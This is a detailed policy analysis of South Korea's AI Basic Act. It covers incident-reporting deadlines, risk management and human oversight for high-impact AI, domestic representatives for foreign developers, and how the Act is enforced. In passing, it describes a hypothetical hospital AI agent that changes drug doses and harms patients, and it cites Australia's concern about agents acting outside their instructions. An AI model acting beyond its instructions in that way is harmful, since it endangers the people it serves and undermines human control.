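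BSA wants the reporting period to start when a company confirms an incident. That would give companies certainty, but they could postpone the deadline by investigating slowly. It would be better to start the period when the company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, provided that MSIT accepts a first report that turns out to be partly wrong. The company would still need to decide whose belief counts. If only the chief executive's does, the period might not start until she learns of the incident, even if the engineers are already convinced.

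BSA also points out that the draft does not specify whether the developer or the deployer must report. A developer may never learn of an incident in a customer's service unless the deployer tells it. The developer would not be late, because the 24 hours start only when it becomes aware of the incident, but it could then see an advantage in not hearing about problems. Requiring deployers to inform the developer promptly would remove that advantage and give the safety committee information it could not collect itself.

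BSA's objection to the 15-day deadline is stronger. Two weeks may be enough to switch off an agent and count the patients it harmed, but not to find out why it changed the doses. BSA would require the final report "as soon as practicable", with no fixed limit, which would largely let the developer decide how long to take. MSIT could keep the deadline but accept an interim report if the developer explained what it did not yet know and when it expected to finish.

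BSA also thinks companies should be allowed to use their existing incident procedures, such as those based on the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, an American set of practices, or ISO/IEC 27035, an international standard for handling security incidents. This makes sense when somebody breaks into a system, but it would help less in the hospital example, where there was no attack and a procedure that starts with a security alert might never have begun.

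BSA also warns that developers may assess fewer risks if they have to report every risk that becomes real. The definition gives them less reason to do this than BSA suggests, because an event counts as an incident whether or not the company had listed the risk beforehand. A developer that never considered wrong doses would still have to report the patient in intensive care. But an earlier assessment could embarrass the company by showing that it knew of the danger and released the agent anyway. Developers therefore still have an incentive to assess fewer risks, which is a reason to let someone outside the product team decide which risks the company assesses.

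Fast reporting matters because many customers use the same model. In the example, each day the developer delays its report leaves patients in 39 other hospitals exposed to the same fault. A regulator that hears within a day can warn those hospitals even if the developer is reluctant to. This benefit depends on MSIT having staff who can read and act on a report just as quickly, including on weekends and holidays.

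Australia's government said in November that OpenAI had not disclosed enough in its September report on the break-in at a government website. It announced plans for a law on independent evaluation and incident reporting, partly so that the authorities could detect early when agents act outside their instructions and respond quickly. The government's dissatisfaction with a voluntary disclosure supports compulsory reporting in general. It is weaker evidence for a 24-hour deadline, because the complaint, as ZDNet Korea describes it, was about how much OpenAI disclosed, and a report written within a day will usually contain less.

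### How the deadlines compare with those abroad

BSA says the 24-hour deadline is out of step with the "considerably longer reporting timelines" in the EU and California. The table uses BSA's figures for those two jurisdictions and ZDNet Korea's for New York, whose law takes effect in 2027. The last column shows the deadlines if each reporting period starts at 10:00 on 5 April 2027.

| Rules | Incidents covered | Time allowed | Date due |
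|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, August 2026 draft | Safety incidents involving covered AI | 24 hours for the first report, then 7 and 15 days from that report | 6 April, then 13 and 21 April |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 if the incident may have caused a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 20, 15 or 7 April |
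| California | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 20 or 6 April |
| New York | Serious safety incidents | 72 hours | 8 April |

The figures only partly support BSA's complaint. California also requires a report within 24 hours when someone's life is in immediate danger, as in the hospital example if the agent were still running. The EU allows only two days for the most serious disruptions. Unlike California and the EU, Korea would apply its 24-hour deadline to every incident, including one that had exposed personal data but put nobody in physical danger. MSIT could address much of the objection by keeping the 24-hour deadline for threats to life and allowing more time for other incidents.

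The Korean draft also requires more information than the first deadlines alone suggest. A developer in California that reports on 20 April may have had 15 days to prepare, but by then a developer in Korea must have sent two reports and has one day left to finish the third. A company operating in both places would probably organise its incident team around the Korean timetable and use the same findings for California.

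Article 73 is also an imperfect comparison because it covers high-risk AI systems, which the EU defines largely by use, so their nearest Korean counterpart is high-impact AI. The nearest European counterpart to covered AI is general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks to society as a whole. Article 55 of the EU law and the safety and security chapter of its Code of Practice apply to these models. Korea AISI's *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (2026) explains that the code is voluntary, but that a developer that does not follow it may find it harder to prove that it has met its legal duties. Korea's safety guideline is also non-binding, but the published accounts do not describe a similar effect on the burden of proof. A Korean safety committee therefore has less to gain from pointing out that the company has departed from it.

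### What the texts require of people

Article 32 does not mention a committee or officer. Published accounts of the two draft notices do not mention a named person in charge of safety, a dedicated unit, approval by senior management or independence from product teams. BSA, a trade group, commented on only three articles of the August draft, so the others may contain such rules. But BSA objected to a 15-day deadline, so it would probably also have objected to a compulsory independent safety unit.

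The only clear recommendation is the guideline's advice on independent risk assessors. Accounts of the guideline do not mention any need for senior managers to approve the assessors' findings, but its section on evidence could give the advice some practical effect. If MSIT expects the results to show who carried out the assessment, a developer whose product team assessed its own model would have to disclose that.

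Article 32 also puts some indirect pressure on companies to give someone on duty the power to switch off a dangerous model. A risk management system has to respond to safety incidents, and it arguably cannot do that if nobody on duty has this power. MSIT could find such a system inadequate under the Act itself, even without a notice. If the 24-hour deadline becomes law, companies will have a further reason to decide in advance who can declare an incident and report it. However, they could meet both requirements by giving all these powers to the head of product, whose bonus may depend on keeping the product running.

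Article 32 does not protect employees who disagree with that person or who report risks to people outside the company. California's law does protect staff who make such reports, according to ZDNet Korea. An engineer who believed that a Korean developer was hiding an incident would have to rely on other laws.

Korea's rules on high-impact AI are more specific about who manages risk. Baker Botts reports that the decree requires operators of such AI to name a responsible manager and provide contact details. Bae, Kim & Lee notes that the draft guideline on operators' responsibilities also called for a risk management unit or designated staff. A small company that sells software for ranking job applicants may therefore have to name the person responsible for the software's risks, while Article 32 does not require this of the developer of a far more powerful model.

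## Managing risk and human oversight for high-impact AI

A Korean company far below Article 32's compute threshold may still have to manage risk internally under Article 34, which applies to high-impact AI. For most Korean companies, a safety committee's legal work is more likely to come from Article 34 than from Article 32.

### Which uses are high-impact

An AI system is high-impact if it meets a two-step test, which Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025) describes. The system has to operate in a field that the Act lists, and it has to be likely to affect life, physical safety or basic rights significantly, or to put them at risk. In CSET's translation of Article 2, the fields are:

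- energy supply
- production of drinking water
- systems for providing and using health care
- medical devices, including digital ones
- nuclear materials and facilities
- analysis of faces, fingerprints and other biometric data for criminal investigations or arrests
- judgements that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan decisions
- the main operation of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems
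- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as who qualifies for a service
- assessment of children from early childhood to secondary education

The Act lets the government add high-impact fields by decree, but Seoul Shinmun (2026), a daily newspaper, still counted ten in September 2026. The item on hiring and loans lists these only as examples, so it might also cover an AI that chooses tenants or sets insurance premiums.

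For the second step, the draft decree of September 2025 required the minister to consider the field, the extent, severity and frequency of the risks to basic rights, and any special features of the field, as Chambers (2025) reported. MSIT's draft guideline added a comparison with the situation before the AI was introduced. According to Bae, Kim & Lee, a company considers which right is at stake and how far the AI raises the risk above the existing level. For example, an AI that misses three tumours in 1,000 scans raises the risk if doctors miss two, but lowers it if they miss ten. In later commentary, the firm adds that a company should also consider the AI's benefits and whether society accepts it. Under these criteria, a company could argue that its system is not high-impact even if it is used in a sensitive field.

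### Self-assessment and the request to the ministry

Article 33 requires a company to review whether its AI is high-impact before it offers the product. If it is, the company can start on its duties without asking anyone. If the company is unsure, it can ask MSIT for confirmation by submitting an overview of the service and supporting documents, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026). Under the draft guideline, MSIT could consult an expert committee, and Baker Botts expects the courts to settle any remaining dispute. MSIT issued the final guideline on 22 January 2026 and revised it a week later, according to Digital Policy Alert.

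Neither Shin & Kim nor DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* gives a time limit for the ministry's answer. A company with a launch date should therefore check the decree or ask MSIT's help desk about the limit before it files. Waiting for an answer is a poor reason to postpone the safety measures, because the duty depends on how people use the AI, not on whether MSIT has confirmed its status.

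*How to Screen for High-Impact AI in Korea* (2026), a guide on a Korean lawyer's website, suggests that companies keep a simple record of their self-assessment. The company marks the system as in scope, out of scope or pending, then describes how the system works, whom it affects, and how serious, likely and reversible the harm could be. The record also includes the evidence for the conclusion, the reviewer's name and the date.

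This record is most useful when the company concludes that its AI is out of scope. Article 34's record-keeping rule applies only to high-impact AI, so a company that decides it has none could otherwise have no record of how it reached that decision. DLA Piper's list of duties that MSIT may investigate includes Article 34 but not the self-assessment. A careless review therefore creates legal risk for a company mainly if the AI turns out to be high-impact and the company has not taken the required measures. As with Article 32, the Act lets the company choose the reviewer.

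### What the duties require

Article 34 lists five measures and allows for others. MSIT's guideline on operators' responsibilities explains these measures and quotes the decree and an article from a notice on the same subject.

The notice requires both developers and deployers to set up a risk management plan, with a policy and an organisation to carry it out. They have to follow the plan throughout the AI's life, review it periodically and keep track of changes. In practice, staff have to identify what could go wrong, rate each risk, decide what to do about it and improve the policy as they learn. A company that builds on an open-source model cannot inspect how the original developer trained it, so the guideline suggests checking for known weaknesses, concentrating on testing inputs and outputs, and possibly preparing to switch to another model. The resulting records are the plan, its change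 history and a file of risk ratings and tests.

A company must also be able to explain the AI's final result and the main criteria behind it, and to outline the training data, as far as technically possible. According to Bae, Kim & Lee, developers prepare the explanations and deployers give them to users. The developer has to know the amount and format of its data and how it collected and preprocessed them. The guideline allows more general explanations for results that matter little, so a refused bank loan would require a more detailed explanation than the order in which an app displays its products.

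User protection begins during development, with lawful data collection, secure design and tests of unusual cases. Once the service is running, the company has to monitor it in real time, collect complaints and protect users' rights. Baker Botts' account of the draft notice also includes compensation for harm. A deployer needs a procedure for users who object to a decision, and the guideline's examples include having a human expert review it. The evidence for these measures is mostly test results, monitoring logs and complaint files.

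For human oversight, the developer has to design the system so that people can intervene, with ways to interrupt it or restore an earlier version. Operating the system requires regular inspections and training, with the developer training the deployer and the deployer training its users. Nobody has to watch the system around the clock, and a company can assign oversight to existing staff. According to the guideline, the key requirement is that the company clearly define the authority and criteria for intervening immediately when something goes wrong.

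This is much closer to formal authority than anything in Article 32, if the company puts the overseer's powers in writing. But the guideline is only advice, and the power to interrupt a running system does not include the power to block its launch.

Finally, the company must document the measures it has taken and keep the evidence for five years, on paper or electronically. The guideline provides a standard form, the safety and trust document, but a company can adapt it or refer to records it already has. If an investigator asks years later why nobody stopped a faulty system, these records should show who knew about the fault and what they did.

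A sixth item in the Act covers any other safety measure that the presidential council on AI deliberates on and adopts. The council could perhaps use it to ask for independent risk officers without a new statute.

The notice is less binding than notices usually are, because Article 34 lets the minister set detailed measures by notice but only recommend that companies follow them. It is unclear whether MSIT has issued this notice in final form, but even a final version would not make its details separate legal duties.

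### Publishing the risk organisation and naming the overseer

Two requirements in the final decree bear directly on authority inside a company. Under Article 27, an operator of high-impact AI must post the main contents of its risk management plan, including its risk management policy and organisational structure, at its premises or on its website. The operator must also post the name and contact details of the person who manages and supervises the AI, so a job title or a general customer service number would not be enough.

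Companies can leave out trade secrets. The guideline advises companies worried about revealing them to focus on their management system and users' rights rather than technical specifications, so a company would have trouble using the exception to hide its whole risk organisation.

These rules make it easier for outsiders to see whom the risk team reports to. If the published structure puts the team under the head of product, customers and journalists can ask why. But the decree does not require the company to publish what the team may decide, whether management can overrule it or how its members can be removed. A company could therefore list an impressive-looking committee without disclosing that it only gives advice.

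Naming the overseer has a similar limit, because the company could name the head of product, or a junior employee who has no power to stop anything. But employees who know their names will appear on the website have good reason to demand written powers first, since they will receive the complaints if the system fails.

The guideline is firmer than the decree on independence. It recommends separating risk management from the development department, though companies need not create a new unit. It also calls on larger operators to have an independent internal body assess their AI, or to obtain outside verification. The guideline notes that the Personal Information Protection Act already requires companies to let their privacy officers work independently, and treats this as a lesson for AI risk bodies. Article 34 currently gives AI risk officers no equivalent protection.

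### How developers and deployers share the work

The decree treats a deployer as having carried out any measures on risk management, explanation and user protection that the developer has already carried out, provided that the deployer has not substantially changed the system's functions. A clinic chain that offers patients an AI service could therefore adopt the developer's risk management plan as its own.

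The rule does not cover human oversight or records. The clinic chain still needs someone who can step in when the AI fails, and it has to keep its own evidence. This is sensible because a developer in Seoul cannot supervise what happens in a clinic in Busan. A company that buys a finished system and offers it as a service therefore still needs some internal authority over it.

Under the guideline, a deployer becomes a developer if it changes an AI so much that the AI is no longer essentially the same, considering its performance, safety, purpose, field of use and reliability. Shin & Kim gives Wrtn Technologies, which offers a writing service based on AI models, as a possible example of a deployer. If a company like this built a loan-screening system on a general-purpose language model, it would count as the developer of high-impact AI under the guideline, even if it had not trained the model.

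A deployer can ask the developer for the material it needs, but the decree only requires the developer to try to cooperate, so a safety team may still depend on the contract to get test results. Companies that have already taken equivalent measures under other laws listed in an annex to the decree do not have to repeat them.

### Assessing effects on basic rights

Under Article 35, operators of high-impact AI should make efforts to assess in advance how a product will affect people's basic rights. This wording is weaker than Article 34's, and a company that tried but produced a thin assessment would be hard to fault. The draft decree required assessments to cover the people or groups the AI could affect, the rights at stake, and the social and economic effects on those rights. The draft guideline added patterns of use, measures to prevent harm and compensate for losses, and plans for improvement.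 According to DLA Piper, the amendment promulgated in January 2026 strengthened the protection of vulnerable groups in these assessments.

The main incentive to conduct an impact assessment is commercial. MSIT's impact assessment guideline quotes the rule that public bodies must give priority consideration to products that have undergone one. A company that hopes to sell software to a city government therefore has much more reason to do an assessment than a company that sells only to private employers. Article 35 does not require either company to change its product in response to the findings. If a safety committee found that a system discriminates against older applicants, the article would not stop the company from selling it, although other laws might.

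### A hiring service from self-assessment to published plan

Suppose a Seoul software company with 60 employees uses an open-source Korean language model with 33 billion active parameters to build a service that ranks job applicants. Fifty employers use the service for a total of 200,000 applications a year. It moves the lowest-ranked 60 per cent, or 120,000 applications, into a folder that recruiters rarely open.

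The company first checks that hiring is on the list of fields, then considers the effect on applicants. It estimates that recruiters working alone wrongly rejected 4,000 suitable applications a year and that the service wrongly rejects 6,000. The increase of 2,000 supports a finding of high impact. Even if the service had cut the errors to 3,000, the company would have to consider that one fault in it could affect an applicant at all 50 employers, whereas a careless recruiter affects an applicant at only one. It records the service as in scope and sees no need to ask MSIT. A tool that only booked interview times would probably have been out of scope.

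The company then works out its role. It is a developer because it has turned a general-purpose model into a hiring system, and it cannot rely on measures that the model's original developer took for other uses. It is also a deployer because it offers the service to customers. As MSIT reads the Act, the 50 employers are users and have no duties under Article 34.

Next, the company forms a risk group from an engineer outside the product team, its privacy officer and its head of quality, all of whom keep their existing jobs. It names the head of quality as overseer and gives her written authority to suspend the ranking if women's selection rate falls below 80 per cent of men's. In the first monthly check, the service selects 44 per cent of men and 34 per cent of women, a ratio of 77 per cent. She can therefore switch off the ranking that day and have recruiters read the applications.

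| What the decree requires the company to post | What this company posts |
|---|---|
| Main contents of the risk management plan, including policy and organisation | The three-person risk group reports to the chief executive, reviews every model update and checks selection rates monthly |
| Main contents of the explanation plan | The ranking uses skills, experience and test answers; a short description of the training data follows |
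| User protection measures | Employers can have a person review any ranking within five working days |
| Overseer's name and contact details | The head of quality's name, telephone number and email address |

The company keeps the full plan, the test results and a log of each suspension for five years. It does not have to publish the 80 per cent rule or the head of quality's power to suspend the ranking, so the published page could have looked the same even if the company had not given her that power.

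The page also does little for the applicants, who are most likely to suffer from a bad ranking. DLA Piper notes that Article 3 separately lets people affected by an AI ask for an explanation where this is technically and reasonably possible. In an impact assessment, the company would identify the applicants as an affected group, and it could then choose to let them request a human review as well.

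### How companies have used the procedure, and the dispute over its scope

Companies had made only about ten requests for confirmation by September 2026, according to Seoul Shinmun. Many systems could still be high-impact, since a company that is sure of its status has no need to ask. A company with doubts may also prefer not to ask, because a request could bring new duties and not asking carries little immediate risk during the grace period. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how many companies have set up risk plans or named overseers.

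Critics disagree about what is wrong with the high-impact category. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Debate intensifies ahead of AI basic Act implementation* (2025) reported that civil society groups called the planned regulation "virtually non-existent". Many critics thought the definition of "high-risk AI" subject to safety management was much too narrow. They may have meant the compute threshold in Article 32 rather than the list of fields, as the two are often confused in Korean debate. The complaint partly applies to the list too, because Article 34 does not cover an AI outside the ten fields, however much harm it does. For example, a companion chatbot that encouraged a lonely teenager to harm himself would be an obvious candidate for risk management, but it would not clearly fit any of the ten fields.

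Industry has complained mainly about vagueness. 전수봉 (2025), in *AI 기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향*, a report for the free-market think tank CFE, described companies' fear that the government could apply the unclear category widely. CCIA (2025), a technology trade group based in Washington, asked MSIT to settle the scope of high-impact AI and to separate developers' duties more clearly from deployers'. The rule that lets deployers rely on a developer's measures meets part of this request, but telling an ordinary adaptation from a substantial change still requires judgement. ITIF objected instead that labelling AI as high-impact creates paperwork rather than real accountability. The hiring example partly supports ITIF, since a company can publish accurate information about an overseer who has no power. But the overseer's published name and reporting line are more than paperwork if customers use them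 to ask who can stop the system.

MSIT has responded to complaints about vagueness with its help desk and a revision of the guidelines. An official told Seoul Shinmun on 17 September that the ministry was revising the guidelines for determining which AI is high-impact and for operators' responsibilities. The ministry is collecting cases of harm to make the criteria more specific. It aims to finish in January 2027 and publish by the middle of that year at the latest.

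The ministry has conceded less to those who want a broader category. The US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration describes the ministry's approach as "minimum regulation". Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, said that Korea could not risk slowing AI development and talked about developing it responsibly instead. New guidelines can clarify the ten fields, but adding another would require amending the decree or the Act. The guidelines could help internal safety bodies more by explaining what powers a named overseer should have, although this too would be advisory.

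## Appointing a domestic representative for a foreign developer

The duties on covered and high-impact AI also bind foreign companies, but MSIT cannot easily question a company that has no office in Korea. Article 36 therefore requires larger foreign operators without a Korean address or place of business to appoint a domestic representative, a person or company in Korea that deals with the ministry on their behalf.

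### Which companies must appoint a representative

Article 29 of the enforcement decree contains four tests, and a company that meets any one of them must appoint a representative. iNews24's *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* (2026), a column by the lawyer Lee Su-kyung, lists them:

- The company's revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won.
- Its revenue from AI services in the previous year was at least 10 billion won.
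- It had an average of at least one million users a day in Korea over the last three months of the previous year.
- MSIT has fined it for ignoring an order to stop or correct a breach.

Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry* applies the fourth test to "AI deployers", but Shin & Kim and iNews24 apply it to developers too. The broader reading is more likely, because Chambers also uses "AI deployers" for everyone the guidelines cover, and some of those guidelines are for developers.

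Most summaries do not specify whether revenue means worldwide or Korean sales, but the decree's wording suggests worldwide sales. According to the text iNews24 gives, the decree limits the user test to Korea but does not limit revenue this way. It also requires companies to convert revenue into won at the previous year's average exchange rate, which makes most sense for accounts kept in a foreign currency. Asia Business Daily described the 1 trillion won figure in the September 2025 draft as annual sales "based on headquarters". It did not use that phrase for AI-service revenue, so the evidence that this test covers worldwide sales is weaker, although the wording does not limit it to Korea either.

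On this reading, the AI-service test applies to far smaller companies than the total revenue test. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* converts 10 billion won to $6.6 million and 1 trillion won to $662 million. The exchange rate can also determine whether a company must appoint a representative. Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act*, written when the decree was still a draft, converted 1 trillion won to about $750 million. A company with revenue of $700 million would be below the 1 trillion won threshold at that rate (933 billion won) but above it at the more recent rate (1.06 trillion won).

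Because all three size tests use the previous year's figures, they can miss a new service. If a foreign chatbot launched in January 2027 and had three million Korean users a day by February, its developer would not meet the user test until 2028. Unless the developer had enough revenue in 2026, it could spend most of its first year in Korea without a representative.

### What the representative does and who is liable

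The representative has three tasks under the Act. It submits the developer's Article 32 results to MSIT, asks the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and supports the operator in carrying out the Article 34 measures for high-impact AI. This support includes checking that the documents on those measures are accurate and up to date.

All three tasks concern covered or high-impact AI, but whether a company must appoint a representative depends mostly on its size. A foreign company that offers only an ordinary chatbot may therefore have to appoint a representative who has almost nothing to do. The tasks don't include the transparency duty in Article 31 or handling complaints from users. The Act gives users little more than published contact details, although iNews24 calls the representative a way for them to reach foreign companies.

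MSIT's August 2026 draft notice also leaves unclear who would send urgent incident reports, which it separates from the results that the representative submits. A foreign developer should decide in advance whether its headquarters or its representative will send the urgent reports.

The representative can be an individual or a company, including a law firm, with an address or place of business in Korea. The representative need not be a Korean national, according to MSIT help desk material cited by iNews24, although CSET uses the term "Korean representative". The representative needs to know Korean well enough to communicate with users and give regulators accurate documents. The operator sends MSIT the representative's name, address, telephone number and email address, publishes the same details online, and updates the filing promptly if the representative changes.

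Under Article 36(3), if the domestic representative breaks the Act while carrying out its tasks, the law treats the breach as the operator's own. A foreign developer therefore cannot avoid liability by blaming its representative for a false submission. A January 2026 overview of the Act by the law firm Cooley calls the representative "legally responsible" for responding to government inquiries and safety reports, which describes its tasks accurately but is misleading about liability. Failing to appoint a representative is a separate breach, for which MSIT can fine the operator.

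### A lab with no Korean office and a lab with a subsidiary

Suppose an American lab with no office in Korea earns $50 million a year from AI services, including $1 million in Korea, where it has 40,000 users a day. At the International Trade Administration's exchange rate, its worldwide AI revenue is about 76 billion won. That is far below the total revenue threshold but more than seven times the threshold for AI services, so the lab must appoint a representative. If the decree counted only Korean revenue, the lab's total would be 1.5 billion won and it would not have to appoint one.

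The lab appoints a Seoul law firm as its representative. One of the lab's products automatically rejects some job applicants and passes the rest to recruiters. The lab is unsure whether this is high-impact AI because, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’*, an MSIT official said in January that hiring AI does not count if human resources staff make the final decision. The law firm asks MSIT for confirmation, and the ministry finds the product high-impact. The firm then has to help with the Article 34 measures and check the documents. If the lab's engineers change the product in June without telling the firm, it may still treat the March risk management plan as accurate. The lab would be liable for the error, so it has reason to keep its representative informed.

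A second lab earns $2 billion a year and has a subsidiary in Seoul that sells subscriptions and supports customers, while headquarters in California runs the service. An MSIT official told 이나연 of ZDNet Korea in August 2026 that the duty depends on who actually operates the service, and that a company may need a representative even if it has a Korean subsidiary. The International Trade Administration describes the duty as particularly relevant to companies without a local entity, which might suggest, contrary to MSIT's position, that this lab is exempt.

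On MSIT's view, then, the second lab must appoint a representative. The text of Article 36 supports this, because a subsidiary is legally separate from its parent, and the parent that operates the service may have no Korean address of its own. The lab could still argue in court that an office selling its service is its "place of business". Its case for exemption would be stronger if the subsidiary operated the service, because the operator would then be a Korean company. The lab can meet the requirement by appointing its subsidiary.

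### Which companies have appointed a representative

이나연 reported that by 7 August 2026, Anthropic was the only foreign company to have both appointed a representative and completed its filing with MSIT. Google had applied and was correcting its application. OpenAI had not completed a filing, although Money Today's *OpenAI marks one year since establishment of Korean subsidiary* (2026) shows it had operated a Korean subsidiary for about a year.

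Anthropic chose its subsidiary, Anthropic Korea LLC, as its domestic representative and designated a legal executive at headquarters to act for the subsidiary, according to Seulgi Son of DigitalToday. It did this before ZDNet Korea covered the opening of its Seoul office in June. An executive at headquarters is more likely than an outside law firm to know what the safety staff have found, though the appointment alone does not guarantee it.

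A ministry official told Son in May that OpenAI was subject to the duty, and OpenAI said it would comply. MSIT says the grace period postpones penalties but not the duty. The official said companies were still working out details such as the representative's authority. According to the official, they worried less about fines than about how compliance with Korean law would affect their contracts and their position under international law.

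Industry observers told 이나연 that the large companies were already talking to MSIT through other channels, so a formal appointment did not seem urgent, and that some may have been waiting for the rules to change. In May, Cho In-chul of the ruling Democratic Party and others introduced a bill that would give priority to Korean subsidiaries as representatives and require companies to report any change and name a contact person who can always be reached. The National Information Society Agency, a public body, has also commissioned a study on revising the decree and notices. MSIT planned to meet the main foreign companies before the end of 2026 to ask about the delays and press them to file.

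### Representatives under older Korean laws

Korea's privacy law and its law on information networks already required foreign companies to appoint domestic representatives, and the AI Basic Act took its thresholds for total revenue and users from rules like these. The results were often disappointing. Under the network law, Google, Apple and Meta appointed outside firms that did little more than pass on messages, according to ZDNet Korea. Some companies answered Korean users only with an automated telephone system. After malicious videos targeted the singer Jang Won-young, she could not identify the person behind them through Korean procedures and had to go to an American court.

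The broadcasting regulator had inspected these representatives since 2022, but it had no legal power to do so and depended on the companies' cooperation. In January 2026 Cho introduced a separate bill to require yearly inspections and make representatives hand over information about users in cases such as defamation.

Since 2 October 2025, the privacy law has required a foreign company that has set up a Korean subsidiary to appoint that subsidiary as its domestic representative, instead of an outside firm. Shortly before the change, the privacy regulator found that AliExpress, Temu, Airbnb, BYD and Oracle had already appointed their subsidiaries. It told 16 others, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, to replace the law firms or other companies they had chosen by 2 April 2026. OpenAI updated its Korean privacy policy the day before that deadline.

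A subsidiary is harder to dismiss as just a mailing address, because it has staff and a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the government. But its managers may have no more control over the product than a law firm does. At a parliamentary audit in October 2026, lawmakers asked the head of Google Korea how the company would keep new copies of blocked piracy sites out of its search results. He replied that he had asked headquarters to look at technical measures but did not know when it would answer, according to Segye Ilbo's *또 국감 도마 오른 빅테크…구글 정보유출부터 X 불법게시물까지*. The exchange was not about AI safety, but a subsidiary with so little influence over search results would probably have no more over a model's release.

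### Access to headquarters and power over a release

The Act does not give the representative any power to stop or delay a release. If a developer's Article 32 results show a serious danger, the representative has to submit them, but the developer can launch the model the same day. The Act also lets the developer decide whom the representative reports to, which could be the chief safety officer or a sales manager unfamiliar with risk assessments.

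The operator can replace a representative who asks difficult questions, as long as it appoints another and updates the filing. By asking them, an outside law firm risks losing a client, and the head of a subsidiary may risk losing their job. A representative who doubts the results could threaten to resign. A resignation would at least force the operator to find a successor and tell MSIT about the change.

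The representative has a stronger claim to information about high-impact AI, such as a hiring tool, than about covered AI, which may be far more powerful. For high-impact AI, it has to check that documents are accurate, so it needs to see some of the evidence behind them, such as test results or records of complaints. For covered AI, it only has to submit results, which it could do without seeing the tests behind them. The law does not provide a way to compel headquarters to hand over evidence in either case.

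A foreign developer could fill these gaps in its contract with the representative. The contract could give the representative access to test results, direct contact with the safety committee and the right to refuse to submit a document it believes to be false. These terms would help MSIT get reliable answers, but headquarters would still decide whether to release a model.

### Whether Article 36 evens out the burden

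The government required foreign companies to appoint representatives partly in response to complaints that the Act would burden Korean firms more than their foreign rivals, Seoul Shinmun reported in January 2026. Naver and Google can have the same legal duties, but MSIT can visit Naver's offices and question the people who run its AI. A representative gives the ministry someone to contact at a foreign company too. If the requirement works, it makes enforcement more equal without adding a safety duty that applies only to foreign firms.

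Some in the industry doubted that the requirement would work because they expected the representative to serve as a contact point for headquarters rather than take responsibility. One warned that foreign companies would look for ways around Korean law. Kyunghyang Shinmun reported similar doubts about whether Korea could regulate foreign AI such as Grok, a chatbot that had recently caused controversy over fake images of children. Companies have been slow to file since then, which supports these doubts, but they may move faster once MSIT begins to impose fines.

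ITIF, by contrast, objects that the revenue and user thresholds single out foreign firms for stricter oversight. It would remove the thresholds and apply oversight only to high-impact AI, whatever the developer's nationality. ITIF overstates what Article 36 does, because a representative mainly gives MSIT a way to oversee duties that Korean firms also have. But it is right that size is a poor basis for the requirement. A large foreign company with a harmless chatbot has to appoint a representative, while a small one that sells high-impact software to Korean hospitals may not have to.

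iNews24 notes that the EU instead requires representatives for foreign providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Korea could do something similar by requiring a representative for any foreign operator with covered or high-impact AI. That would match the duty to the representative's tasks, at the cost of a new expense for small foreign companies, some of which might leave the Korean market rather than pay it.

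## What happens when a company does not comply, and how the duties may change

MSIT can fine a company immediately for only a few breaches of the Act, including failing to appoint a domestic representative. If a company breaches a safety duty, the ministry must first order it to fix the breach, and can fine it only if it ignores the order.

### From an investigation to a fine

Article 40 lets MSIT demand documents from a company and send officials to inspect it. In 2025, the Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* called this one of the law's most controversial provisions. The industry feared that a single complaint about unlabelled AI content could start an investigation, and that an investigation could cripple a startup. The government said it might add exceptions through the decree.

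If MSIT finds a breach, it can issue a corrective order. DLA Piper notes that the minister's powers include suspension. A company that ignores an order can be fined up to 30 million won, or about $20,300 at the rate The Korea Herald used in January 2026. The newspaper reported that the Act imposes no other fines and no criminal penalties.

Chambers lists three grounds for a fine under Article 43(1): failing to give users advance notice of AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and ignoring a corrective order. For any other breach, including a breach of the safety duties, MSIT must first issue a corrective order and can fine the company only if it ignores that order.

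| Breach | When MSIT can impose a fine |
|---|---|
| Not telling users in advance that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI (Article 31) | Immediately |
| Not appointing a domestic representative (Article 36) | Immediately |
| Not labelling AI output (Article 31) | Only after the company ignores an order |
| Not assessing and reducing risks, running a risk management system or submitting results for covered AI (Article 32) | Only after the company ignores an order |
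| Not taking the required measures for high-impact AI (Article 34) | Only after the company ignores an order |

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *South Korea Trends and Developments*, read the Act the same way for high-impact AI.

The difference can reasonably be defended. Anyone can check whether a notice appears on a screen, but deciding whether a risk assessment is good enough takes judgement, so a company should have a chance to correct it. The drawback is that a first breach of a safety duty carries no fine. Suppose a developer releases a covered model in March 2027 without assessing it. MSIT investigates in June and, in September, orders an assessment by December. If the developer complies, it pays no fine, although the public has used an unassessed model for nine months. If its safety committee had asked for a delay in March, it could not have warned management that going ahead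 would lead to a fine.

It is less clear what happens if a company refuses to cooperate with an investigation. Cooley lists refusing an inspection among the breaches that MSIT can fine, but Chambers, which cites the article, does not. If Chambers' list is complete, a company could withhold its test results without an immediate fine, and MSIT would have to prove the suspected breach from other evidence.

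### The grace period

For now, the Ministry of Science and ICT has mostly put this process on hold. In November 2025, it announced a grace period of at least one year for fines. By the time the Act took effect, the pause also covered investigations and, according to Shin & Kim, corrective orders. The pause in investigations matters more for the safety duties than the delay to fines, because without investigations the ministry has little chance of learning that a company has no working risk management system.

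The International Trade Administration describes an exception for serious social harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations. If a hospital patient died because an AI agent got the doses wrong, MSIT could investigate at once. It is harder to predict whether a biased hiring tool would count as a human rights violation. Even under the exception, MSIT would have to issue an order before fining a company over the safety duties, so the exception mainly lets the ministry inspect a company and order changes after a disaster.

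The grace period could end as early as 22 January 2027. Before the Act took effect, officials said they might extend it, depending on international standards and market conditions. As of December 2026, MSIT does not appear to have announced an end date or an extension, and there is no public record of an investigation, corrective order or fine under the Act.

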